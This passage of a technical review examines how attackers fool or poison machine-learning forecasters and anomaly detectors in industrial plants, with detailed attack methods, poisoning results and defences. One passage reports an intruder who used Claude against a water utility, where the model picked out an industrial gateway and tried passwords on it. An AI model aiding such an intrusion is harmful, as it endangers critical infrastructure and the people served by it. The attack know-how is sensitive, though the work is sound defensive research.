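The attacker goals in NIST's taxonomy are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Causing a wrong forecast or hiding a fault is an integrity violation. A flood of false alarms is harder to classify, because it violates integrity by making the detector give wrong answers, but its purpose is to take the detector out of use, which is closer to an availability breakdown. The theft of an archive of readings also fits badly, because the taxonomy's privacy attacks extract information from a model, and someone who copies a historian's archive never touches the model. Vassilev and colleagues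 leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, so a defender who used only theirs would have no category for either of the break-ins the Londrina attack needs.

The control-theory scheme has the opposite gap. It assumes that linear equations describe the plant and that the detector uses those equations. It has no entry for training data, so it doesn't cover poisoning or an attacker who learns the plant's behavior from archived data.

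None of the three has a separate entry for the size or timing of the changes, but Bhattacharjee and Das include both. Their "strength" is the average amount by which the attacker falsifies a reading, and their "strategies" include switching the attack on and off and raising the false values so slowly that each step looks like noise. They also object to studies that fix the share of compromised devices in advance or treat only small shares as realistic. They recommend varying the share from very small to large to find where a defence breaks down.

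### Why attackers often can't try things out

In many black-box attacks on machine learning, the attacker submits an input, looks at the output, adjusts the input and repeats. This is practical when a company sells access to its model online. In a plant, the model takes its input from the data path, so the attacker has to change live readings for each try. Erba and colleagues rule out such queries for their black-box attacker because any try might raise the alarm.

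The output may also go to a control room the attacker can't see into, and readings arrive at a fixed pace, which limits how often the attacker can try. At Londrina, with one reading every 15 minutes, 1,000 tries would take more than ten days.

Bouferroum and colleagues assume the opposite. Their black-box attacker can see whether each attempt raises an alert, and they call this the most realistic scenario. Which assumption is right depends on how the plant treats alarms. The detector that Erba and colleagues tested on data from the WADI water testbed wrongly flagged about 1% of normal readings. At one reading a second, that is about 14 minutes of false alarms a day, and operators used to that might ignore a few more. An attacker with a copy of the detector can query it elsewhere at no risk, and a forecasting model with no detector checking its inputs raises no alarms. The description should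 therefore list query access separately and state how many tries the attacker gets and whether they see the result.

### How much skill the attacker needs

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents lower the skill needed to link the steps of an intrusion, though more for office networks than for physical processes. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who used commercial AI models, chiefly Claude, against a Mexican water utility. The intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of operational technology (OT), but Claude recognised an industrial gateway on the office network as a valuable target and tried many passwords on it, without success. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the OT network. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in May, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate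 network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to January 2026 and concluded that attackers still need access, an understanding of the process and engineering details of the particular site. Defenders can therefore still reasonably assume that an attacker lacks access or plant data, but assuming a lack of skill is becoming harder to justify.

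### Two attackers for Londrina

The table describes an outsider, based on the threat model of Santana and colleagues, and an insider at the vendor that runs the plant's cloud. Their paper has no insider, so the insider column is based on the vendor's role in maintaining the cloud that stores the readings. "A" again marks an assumption.

| Entry | Outsider | Insider at the cloud vendor |
|---|---|---|
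| Goal | Increase the forecast error | A: make forecasts too high on chosen days |
| Training data (D) | A significant portion | A: all of it |
| Features (X) | A: knows that the model uses past power output | A: the same, and can see which readings the forecasting program requests |
| Algorithm and parameters (f, w) | Unknown | A: unknown, since the vendor did not build the forecaster |
| Detector | A: unknown | A: unknown |
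| Live readings: read | A: the plant's one series of power readings | A: the same series |
| Live readings: change | The same series, at selected times | A: the same series, at any time |
| Stored readings: change | None | A: all of them |
| Queries | A: none | A: none, if the forecasts never return to the cloud |
| Size of changes | Up to a set amount per reading | A: within what the panels could produce, with no output at night |
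| Timing | At random, every other reading, or in groups | A: slow drift over weeks |
| Computing power | Little, because heavy use could alert the systems that monitor it | A: ample |
| Break-ins needed | Two | None |

The k-of-n constraint does not restrict the attacker here, because the forecaster takes in a single quantity. This makes n equal to 1, so anyone who can tamper at all has k = 1. The attacker's limit is in time, meaning how many readings they change in each input window. A sunlight sensor whose data travelled by another route would make n equal to 2 and provide readings that the false power figures could contradict.

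The insider knows no more about the model than the outsider does but has different access. Someone who can rewrite stored readings can poison the next round of training, which Santana's attacker can't do. Comparing the researchers' copy of the archive with the cloud's version would expose edits the insider made after the researchers copied it, but not earlier ones. Encrypting the link from the plant to the cloud would hinder some outsiders but not the insider.

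Santana and colleagues varied the size and timing of the false readings in their tests, but not how much training data the attacker held. Their results therefore can't show how an attacker with a week of readings would compare with one who had several months.

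## Working out what training data gives an attacker

A plant has more to gain from stopping an attacker from changing its archive of past sensor readings than from keeping the archive secret, because secrecy protects a model less well than one might expect.

### Training a substitute from stolen readings

The attacker trains a substitute model much as the plant's staff trained theirs, by cutting the archive into input windows, pairing each window with the reading that came next, and fitting a model to predict that reading from the window. Unlike the plant's model, the substitute is one the attacker can inspect, so they can calculate how the substitute's error would respond to a small change in any reading.

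In the experiment by Santana and colleagues at the Londrina solar plant, the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method, which computes the perturbation η as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is a window of past readings, y is the value that followed it, θ is the substitute's weights, and J is the substitute's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry per reading, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that reading would raise or lower the error. The attacker chooses ε, the distance each reading moves, and the formula uses nothing from the plant's own model.

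The attacker trains the substitute on half of the stolen data and uses the other half as x and y to compute the perturbation η. They then add η to new readings as they arrive. The perturbation therefore has to work on new data and on a different model from the one used to compute it. Solar output repeats a daily cycle, which probably helps the perturbation work on new data.

The substitute was a logistic regression, much simpler than the two deep networks it stood in for. Logistic regression normally sorts inputs into classes, and Santana and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to predict a quantity. They chose a light model to avoid alerting anyone who monitors a compromised device, but an attacker working on their own computer could train a deep network. The experiment therefore doesn't show the most harm an attacker could do with stolen data.

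### Why the perturbation carries over

Some algebra suggests why such a crude substitute can work. If the substitute has a single output that depends on a weighted sum of the readings, w·x + b, then the gradient of its error with respect to the readings is the weight vector w multiplied by a single number. The sign of that gradient is either sign(w) or −sign(w), depending on whether the forecast was too high or too low. The attacker therefore only needs to learn from the archive whether raising each past reading raises or lowers the forecast.

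The plant's model learned from the same panels in the same weather, so many of those directions will probably be the same for it, even if each reading affects its output by a different amount. Some will differ, because a deep network can respond to the same reading differently in different windows. Gungor and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on the same data tended to be vulnerable to the same perturbations, even when their architectures differed.

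The attacker may not need much data either. *Photovoltaic Generation Forecast*, an earlier study of the same plant by Santana, Silva and colleagues, gave the attacker only the plant's first two months of readings, from one of its six inverters. The attacker used November's 2,880 readings to train the substitute and December's 2,976 to produce the perturbation, which the researchers tested on forecasts for the following March. At the strongest of the four settings they report, forecast error rose by 18–19% for predictions 15 minutes ahead and by 57–78% for predictions a day ahead. The later study gave the attacker a larger share of the data and found much bigger increases, but it also used different test months and newly trained models, so the extra data may not be the reason.

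### When the attacker has the wrong data

If a perturbation worked only when the attacker's substitute model had learned from the plant's own data, a plant could protect its model by guarding its archive. In *DODEM*, Gungor and colleagues tested whether perturbations carry over between datasets, using the four subsets of NASA's simulated engine data. They trained a convolutional network on each subset as a substitute, used it to perturb the test data of every subset, and fed the perturbed data to seven other neural networks that predicted remaining useful life.

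Some substitutes trained on other subsets did more damage than the one trained on the target's own subset, contrary to the researchers' expectations. On the FD002 subset, perturbations from a substitute trained on FD002 produced an average error of 46.7 operating cycles, while those from a substitute trained on FD001 produced 79.9. The engines in FD002's training data lasted between 128 and 378 cycles, so an error of 80 could badly disrupt a maintenance schedule. On FD004, substitutes trained on FD001 and FD003 also did more damage than one trained on FD004.

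Gungor and colleagues don't explain the result. In both examples, the more damaging substitutes were trained on subsets with a single operating condition, while the targets had six. Perhaps a model of a simpler engine pushes the readings more consistently in one direction. The experiment compares the substitutes only with one another. Comparing them with random changes of the same size would have shown how much of the damage depended on what the substitute had learned.

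Even so, the finding suggests that keeping training data secret may not prevent an attack. Instead of stealing it, an attacker might be able to train on data from a similar machine elsewhere, a supplier's demonstration files or a public dataset. For Londrina, the equivalent would be another solar plant's output, though nobody has tried this.

The finding has limits, because all four subsets come from one simulator and record the same 21 sensors. The attacker in this experiment also knew which readings the model took and in what form. The experiment therefore doesn't show that perturbations made with a model of a water plant would fool a model of a turbine, or that hiding details such as the choice of sensors is pointless. An attacker can also use a stolen archive in other ways, such as replaying old recordings. Keeping the training data secret may still make an attack harder, but a defender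 shouldn't count it as a barrier the attacker has to break.

### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

An attacker who can change the archive doesn't need a substitute. Many anomaly detectors learn only from data assumed to be normal. If that data includes an attack, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal.

An attacker doesn't have to cause this. Plant staff may mislabel an old attack, record its start and end times wrongly, or never notice it. Staff at the Polish heat plant blamed a contractor for the stopped turbine, so they could easily have archived that morning's readings as ordinary maintenance.

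Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on data from the SWaT water treatment testbed. They contaminated the training data in three ways:

- Random injection added attack readings, picked at random, to the normal data.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
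- Feature noise left the number of readings unchanged but added small random errors to some of the normal ones.

Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. By the paper's figures, 1% is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes at one reading a second.

The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attack readings that the detector flags):

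F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1. About 12% of the readings in the dataset are attacks, so a detector that flagged every reading would score about 0.22. In the table, the lowest score is the clean score minus the largest drop that Ozbek and colleagues report across all 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1 after contamination | Attacks missed, clean training data |
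|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How badly a neural network reconstructs a 30-reading window | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | How sparse its surroundings are, compared with its neighbours' | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | The angles to nearby training readings | 0.87 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Autoencoder | How badly a neural network reconstructs the reading | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
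| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Whether it falls outside a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | How far it departs from the main patterns of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Histogram score (HBOS) | How rare each sensor's value is on its own | 0.77 | 0.76 | 34% |
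| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from large clusters of normal readings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre that ignores extreme readings | 0.73 | 0.60 | 32% |

Three of the five detectors that scored best on clean data ended up no better than flagging everything. Most of the drop had already happened at 1% random injection, where LOF fell to about 0.40, KNN to 0.34, ABOD to 0.31, and the LSTM autoencoder to 0.44, nearly its worst score.

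LOF, KNN and ABOD all compare a new reading with the few training readings nearest to it. A few attack readings in the training data can therefore make a later attack appear to have many normal neighbours. PCA, the SVM, HBOS and isolation forest summarise the data more broadly, so a few attack readings change them less.

The way the researchers divided the data probably exaggerates this contrast. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned individual readings to training and test sets at random. An attack reading injected into the training data could therefore come from one second before or after a reading in the test data, and a nearest-neighbour method would find the two almost identical. The experiment represents an attacker who plants readings from the same attack they plan to carry out. Its results are weaker evidence about an old attack that was left in the archive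 by mistake and differs from the next one.

In small amounts, similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection, probably because readings near the average vary less. At 10%, it severely harmed LOF, KNN and ABOD. Feature noise had little effect, but it was mild and random, with a spread of 0.15 times each sensor's standard deviation. An intruder who edited stored readings would more likely push them all in a chosen direction, which the experiment didn't test.

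Other choices made the task easier for the defender. Ozbek and colleagues set a new alarm threshold for each contaminated detector using clean validation data in which every attack was correctly labelled. Few plants have a set of labelled attacks like this, and an intruder in the historian might corrupt it as well. The researchers also used only one testbed, tuned some detectors more than others and tested no attack optimised against a particular detector. The lack of such attacks makes PCA's good result especially uncertain, because attackers successfully poisoned PCA detectors in earlier work that the researchers cite.

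Within those limits, the results suggest that a plant choosing PCA over the LSTM autoencoder would have an F1 score about 0.07 lower if its data were clean, but about 0.33 higher in the worst cases tested. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the autoencoder. Isolation forest performed no worse with contaminated data, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when the data were clean, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a detector.

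Some detectors learn from examples labelled as normal or attack, and an attacker can corrupt this training data by changing only the labels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) flipped labels at random in data from a virtual water plant. The area under the curve for a logistic-regression detector fell from 0.755 to 0.49, about the 0.5 expected from random guessing. But they flipped up to 70% of the labels, which anyone who looked at the data would probably notice.

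### Poisoning a detector that keeps retraining

Some plants retrain their detectors regularly because equipment wear and changing operating habits alter what counts as normal. An attacker who controls a live sensor can then poison the training data without breaking into the archive.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, assumed an attacker who controls one sensor and has full knowledge of the detector, including when it will retrain. The attacker might, for example, want to report a low water level while a tank overflows. A sudden false reading would set off an alarm, so the attacker first sends a series of milder ones, each closer to the planned value. As the detector retrains on these readings, it gradually comes to classify them as normal.

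The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Its score for a short run of readings is

g = min over the run ( max over the sensors |x̂ − x| ),

where x is the actual reading and x̂ the reconstruction. To succeed, the attacker must keep g at or below the alarm threshold τ for the planned attack after retraining, for each poisoned reading on the way there, and for ordinary data. Without that last condition, a run of false alarms could give the poisoning away.

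The researchers tried this on seven SWaT attacks that falsified tank levels. When the detector processed two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods hid all seven attacks, four of them with a single poisoned sequence. When it processed ten or more, the same method hid six. Earlier the same year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) had reported that an autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. Such different results from overlapping teams suggest that the success of poisoning depends heavily on the settings.

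The alarm threshold is one of those settings. For four of the seven attacks it was 0.2, on a scale where each sensor's normal range is 1, so a reading could be wrong by a fifth of its range without an alarm. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT, and that lower thresholds made poisoning slower or impossible, so a well-tuned detector would have been harder to attack. Many of the attacks also needed more poisoned data than original training data, which would give staff a long time to notice a problem.

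Two other changes to the detector made poisoning harder. One was using longer sequences, which lowered the average F1 from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The other was running a detector with short sequences alongside one with long sequences. In one test on artificial data, poisoning the pair took 62 poisoned sequences, compared with 8 and 5 for the two detectors separately.

A real process also reacts to false readings, and recorded data can't show that reaction. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore moved the attack to a simulated chemical plant. Its controllers responded to the poisoned readings and sometimes shut the plant down before the planned attack had begun. The researchers had to train one extra model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. With these models, all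 four planned attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. But the researchers trained the extra models on many trial attacks in the simulator, and an intruder in a working plant could hardly run such trials without a good simulator of that plant.

Poisoning also depended more than the engine perturbations did on knowing the defender's model. In tests on artificial signals, poison designed for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 configurations, although it did push the network's scores in the direction the attacker wanted. Hiding the type of detector may therefore protect against poisoning better than hiding the data protects against evasion. Partial success might still be enough for an attacker who only needed to weaken the detector.

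### Protecting the archive

Of the people and programs that use a historian, only the program that collects readings and perhaps an engineer who corrects faulty records need to write to it. A plant can withdraw write permission from the rest with little disruption, although it may have to track down an old program that stops working as a result. Restricting who can read the historian is more disruptive, because maintenance staff and contractors use it every day, and the engine experiment suggests the benefit is smaller.

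Exports need their own rules because the historian's permissions don't protect a file once it is on a consultant's laptop. The plant can limit each export to the sensors and months the job requires, or have contractors work on a machine the plant controls. Either choice slows the work, and someone has to maintain the controlled machine.

A digital signature is a code calculated from a file and a secret key that lets anyone check later whether the file has changed. If a plant signs each day's readings before they leave the site, nobody who handles them afterward can edit them unnoticed. At Londrina, this would reveal tampering by an insider at the cloud vendor, provided the vendor doesn't hold the key. Like encryption, a signature can't correct a value that was already false, so live readings need other protection.

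Keeping a version of every training set, with a note of which model it trained, lets staff go back to the last good one after they discover tampering. Storage costs little, since a year of SWaT's 51 channels at one reading a second is about 1.6 billion values, or 13 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Administration is the larger burden, because somebody has to look after the signing keys, and every legitimate correction to the archive needs a new signed version.

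Neither signatures nor access limits stop the slow poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues describe, because the false readings arrive by the normal route. Somebody has to review new data before the plant retrains on it. The detector can't do this alone, because the attacker designs each poisoned reading to pass it. Small changes add up over time, so they are easier to see when the new data is compared with readings from many months ago rather than last week's. Staff can also test each retrained detector on a fixed set of known attacks, stored out of reach of the plant network, and hold the detector back if it misses an attack that the previous version caught.

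Reviewing training data takes engineers' time and delays retraining, and the delay can make a model less accurate. In the earlier study by Santana and colleagues, the average error of the deep networks' day-ahead forecasts fell from almost 8 kilowatts to nearly 5 as the training data grew from one month to four, though some of that may reflect differences between the test months. A new plant that held its data back for a long review would lose part of that improvement. A plant with several years of readings would probably lose much less accuracy by waiting another month, unless its equipment or operating routine had just changed.

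## Measuring how far altered inputs can move a forecast

An attacker who can change each reading only slightly may still move a forecast by a large amount if there are many readings and all the changes push the output in the same direction.

### How small changes add up

The attacker in the Londrina study uses the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised in 2014 to fool image classifiers. The method shifts every reading up or down by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the substitute model's error.

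For small changes, the error rises by roughly η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + …, where ηᵢ is the change to reading i and gᵢ is how fast the error rises as that reading rises. If no reading may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every reading moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the error, even where gᵢ is close to zero. The method therefore uses only the sign of each gᵢ.

Suppose a forecaster is a weighted sum of 96 readings, one day's worth at Londrina, each with a weight of 0.1. Shifting one reading by 0.05 moves the output by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which nobody would notice. Shifting all 96 by that amount in the worst direction moves it by 96 × 0.005 = 0.48, nearly half the range of an output that runs from 0 to 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the output by only √96 × 0.005, or about 0.05. The worst-case shifts therefore move the output about ten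 times as far as random ones, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tested two models against an attacker who could change predicted wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The first model forecast the output of single wind farms for the next eight hours from one wind speed per hour, and the attack raised its error from 12.9% of installed capacity to 15.3%. The second forecast wind power for the whole of Germany from five weather maps at a time, each with 8,500 grid cells, and its error rose from 5.2% to 46.2%. The larger number of inputs may explain why the second model's error rose more. Even the most harmful of 100 random noise trials barely affected either model.

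According to the power curve of a common turbine, a real change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never change output by more than 10% of capacity. The map-based model's reaction therefore had little to do with the physics of wind. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the two models reacted differently because they had different numbers of inputs, although they also differed in type and training data.

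Unlike a weighted sum, a deep network produces a forecast whose slope with respect to each reading changes as the readings change. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recalculating the slopes after each one and keeping every reading within ε of its true value. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent are two nearly identical versions of this approach.

Anyone attacking a live forecast also lacks the true outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, replace it with the model's own forecast plus a little noise. Without the noise, the squared error and its gradient would both be zero, so the attacker would have no direction in which to change the inputs.

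### How plant data limits the attacker

The figure of 0.48 assumes that the attacker can move every reading either way. Real readings leave less room.

Solar panels produce nothing at night. If 48 of the 96 readings fall at night and the attacker cannot change them, the largest possible shift drops to 0.24. Kortmann and Cramer, who attacked forecasts of electricity prices, removed any change to night-time solar figures and set negative values to zero, because such values would be easy to detect. In some cases, these corrections removed a large part of the perturbation.

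Most physical quantities also change gradually. The weights in the example could hardly all be +0.1 in a working forecaster, because a steady input of 0.5 would then produce an output of 4.8. If they instead alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the attacker can still reach 0.48, but only by raising one reading and lowering the next all day, which would look like a sawtooth on a plot. Raising every reading by 0.05 would have no effect, because the contributions cancel. A sawtooth would stand out in a tank level, though less so in solar output on a day of passing clouds.

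Correlated sensors restrict the attacker further where a model takes in several of them, which Londrina's forecaster does not.

An attacker who can change only 24 of the 96 readings can move the output by 0.12 if all the weights are equal, but they seldom are. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) attacked electricity demand forecasts by altering only the weather inputs with the largest gradients. Changing ten at a time raised one network's squared error 2.4 times as much, on average, as a standard gradient attack that didn't select inputs this way. Their method reselects the ten inputs at each step, so it may alter more than ten in total. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the most recent readings usually have the largest gradients. An intruder with access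 for only a short time before a forecast may therefore do much of the damage that longer access would allow.

These limits help only if a person or program checks the data against them, because a forecasting program without such checks will accept data that shows solar power being generated at midnight.

### Londrina without a detector

Santana and colleagues attacked two deep networks. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window in order and carries a memory forward, while a temporal convolutional network (TCN) passes filters over the window. The table shows each network's root-mean-square error in watts with no detector in place. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and actual output, so large misses count more.

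| ε | LSTM error | Increase | TCN error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,370 | – | 1,388 | – |
| 0.05 | 2,466 | 80% | 4,539 | 227% |
| 0.10 | 4,357 | 218% | 3,161 | 128% |
| 0.15 | 6,427 | 369% | 11,262 | 711% |
| 0.20 | 8,213 | 499% | 14,746 | 962% |

At the largest perturbation in the table, the LSTM's error was six times its normal value and the TCN's more than ten times. Each figure combines results from three timing patterns, all of which leave some inputs unaltered.

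The TCN's reported error fell when the perturbation doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. The perturbation came from a substitute model and only roughly matches the direction that increases the TCN's error, so a larger step may do less damage. One of the timing patterns picks its targets at random, so the two tests may have altered different inputs. Somebody may also have swapped the two results, since exchanging them would make the TCN's error rise steadily with perturbation size, as the LSTM's does. A simple misprint wouldn't explain the drop, because the percentages match the errors in watts and the paper's text also describes the TCN as the better network at 0.10.

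Santana and colleagues report one number for each combination and no spread over repeated runs, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The two figures differ by about 1,400 watts, as much as the TCN's entire error without an attack. A gap of that size between the LSTM and the TCN is weak evidence that one withstands the attack better. The increases at 0.15 and 0.20 are much larger and appear in both networks, so they are better evidence that the attack works. Training each network several times from different random starting points and reporting the range of errors under attack would resolve most of the doubt.

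The paper also doesn't state the scale of ε. If the researchers scaled power output to run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.20 would be a fifth of the full range, and an operator might well notice it on a clear day. Kortmann and Cramer measured ε in units of roughly one standard deviation of each input, and judged from plots that 0.1 was the most a person might overlook. The same ε can therefore be a much larger change in one study than in another.

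### Predictions of remaining engine life

An attacker can badly distort a prediction with false data without calculating any gradients. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) altered readings from three of the 21 sensors in NASA's simulated engine data, two for temperature and one for pressure. The false readings began at the 130th operating cycle, the average point at which wear sets in, and continued either for 20 cycles or until the end of the data. They differed from the true readings by a random 0.01–0.05% or a constant 0.02%, and the attack model requires them to stay within each sensor's normal limits.

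The table gives the root-mean-square error, in cycles, for the most and least affected of three networks. These are a convolutional network (CNN) and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

| Attack | CNN | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Random, 20 cycles | 46.9 | 19.3 |
| Constant, 20 cycles | 31.5 | 17.6 |
| Random, to the end | 139.2 | 43.8 |
| Constant, to the end | 85.1 | 35.4 |

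Expressing a change as a percentage of the reading can make it seem misleadingly small. If a temperature always stays between 640 and 645 degrees, a 0.05% change is about 0.3 degrees, or 6% of the range the model uses to detect wear. The random changes were also larger on average than the constant ones, which may be the only reason they did more harm.

On one engine, the effect of a 20-cycle attack took more than 45 cycles to fade, probably because the false readings stayed in the input window, which was 80 to 100 cycles long. A shorter window may reduce the effect of an attack. Among four GRUs, the one with a 70-cycle window was the least affected by the attacks, but its error on clean data was 6.9 cycles, compared with 5.4 for the most accurate model, which had an 80-cycle window.

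A later paper, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Mode and Hoque, 2020), used gradients to choose the perturbations. It scaled the 14 sensors whose readings vary and set the perturbation limit ε to 0.3. The one-step method raised the errors of three networks by 194–234%, and 100 small steps raised them by 394–451%. A many-step perturbation made for the CNN also raised the GRU's error from 5.8 cycles to 24.1, compared with about 31.5 for a perturbation made for the GRU itself.

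The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. The strongest gradient attack gave the CNN an error of about 39 cycles, while the cruder attack on three sensors caused an error of 139. A calculated perturbation should do more harm than an arbitrary one of the same size, so the perturbation sizes in the two papers are probably not comparable. Both studies used a subset of the data with one operating condition and one type of fault, and neither checked whether the false readings were consistent with one another, as they would be in a real engine.

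### Whether newer models resist better

Many newer forecasting models are Transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to weight most. *Mind the Intention* (2026), a study of attacks on power-grid forecasts, describes them as increasingly mainstream for long-range forecasting, and *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) calls them common in predicting engine life.

A Transformer held up best in one recent comparison. In *Robustness of Transformer, Long Short-Term Memory, and Light Gradient Boosting Machine Models*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) took data from a 50-megawatt solar plant in Vietnam and raised the sunlight readings by random amounts of up to half their maximum. The Transformer's accuracy stayed fairly stable, the LSTM's fell noticeably, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did worst. But they left the plant's past power output unaltered, and the Transformer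 and LSTM could both rely on it, while LightGBM had no past values at all. At Londrina, the attacker changes past output. The Vietnamese test also covered only six days, and its changes were random rather than calculated, so it is better evidence about faulty sensors than about a skilled attacker.

Zhang and colleagues calculated perturbations for six large forecasting models pretrained on data from many fields. The table shows how much the forecast error rose on solar data, averaged over several attack sizes. One attack used the model's gradients, and the other only submitted trial inputs and observed the outputs. The researchers report no gradient results for two models, which convert their inputs in a way that limits access to gradients.

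| Model | Gradient attack | Trial-input attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 4,879% | 303% |
| Moirai | 105% | 72% |
| TimeMoE | 65% | 143% |
| UniTS | 34% | 6% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 164% |
| Chronos | – | 63% |

These models are all from the same few years, but some resisted attacks far better than others. TimeMoE's results also show why a test needs more than one kind of attack. The model looks fairly resistant to gradient attacks, but attacks using trial inputs did more than twice the damage. The researchers think its design, which sends each input through only some of its parts, disrupts the gradients. That would make the harmful direction harder to calculate but wouldn't remove it.

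Larger models were mostly more vulnerable to gradient attacks, and so were models with longer input windows. When the researchers lengthened the window from 128 readings to 512 and let the attacker change half of them, the error under attack rose more than sevenfold, even though longer windows improved accuracy on clean data. That fits the weighted sum, where each extra reading gives the attacker another input to alter.

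How a model is trained may affect its resistance to altered inputs more than its type does. When Heinrich and colleagues trained their map-based wind model on perturbed inputs, its error under attack fell from 46.2% of capacity to 7.8%, while its error on clean data rose from 5.2% to 6.2%. They tested it with the same kind of attack they had used in training, so a different attack might cause larger errors. How new a model is would be a poor basis for a plant's choice. Testing an attack on the actual model with the plant's own data would be more informative.

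### From forecast error to harm

A forecast does harm only through the decisions people or programs base on it. If a(·) is the decision that follows from a forecast, y is what really happens and C is the resulting cost, then

harm = C( a(x̂′), y ) − C( a(x̂), y ),

where x̂ is the forecast from true readings and x̂′ the forecast from false ones. Only two of the attack studies described here carried out this second step, both in simulation. Kuzlu, Sarp and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of deceptive data attacks with adversarial machine learning*, are typical of the rest: they found neural networks for solar forecasting vulnerable and judged the damage by error alone.

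| Study | What the model predicts | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kortmann and Cramer | Electricity prices | Error and extra cost in euros |
| Chao and colleagues | Electricity demand after a blackout | Error and demand left without power |
| Santana and colleagues | Solar power | Error only |
| Nguyen and Pham | Solar power | Error only |
| Kuzlu and colleagues | Solar power | Error only |
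| Heinrich and colleagues | Wind power | Error only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solar power, electricity use and other series | Error only |
| Mode and colleagues | Remaining engine life | Error only |
| Mode and Hoque | Remaining engine life | Error only |

*Mind the Intention* also cites earlier work in which false data raised the cost of running a grid.

An attack that causes more forecast error can do less financial damage. Kortmann and Cramer modelled factories that shift production to the hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. One attack made the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other tried to invert the day's price pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first caused two to three times as much forecast error but cost the factories less money, because it mostly moved the whole day's forecast prices up or down together. If a factory must use a fixed amount of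 electricity each day, adding the same amount to every hour's price does not change its cheapest production schedule.

The losses were modest when the changes were hard to notice. For a 100-megawatt hydrogen plant, flexible scheduling saved €896,000 in one month. The mirror attack reduced that saving by about €41,000 at ε = 0.1 and by €785,500 at ε = 0.5, but an operator could easily have spotted the larger changes. The attacker in these tests knew the forecasting model completely, so a less informed one would probably do less damage. But the mirror attack is a simple rule of thumb, and an attack calculated from the factory's own scheduling program might cost more.

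A small forecast error can sometimes cause a large outage. Chao and colleagues simulated the recovery of four small sections of a grid after a blackout, with operators reconnecting customers in stages according to forecast demand. In one section, altering as few as four weather inputs left 81% of demand without power. At the stage that failed, operators had planned for 2,822 kilowatts and the true demand was 2,844, a difference of less than 1%, but the generators couldn't increase their output fast enough to cover it. The same section had handled a 21-kilowatt difference one stage earlier, when its generators had more room to adjust their output. Another section recovered fully despite the attack. The harm depended mostly on how much spare capacity was available at the time, which no measure of forecast error includes.

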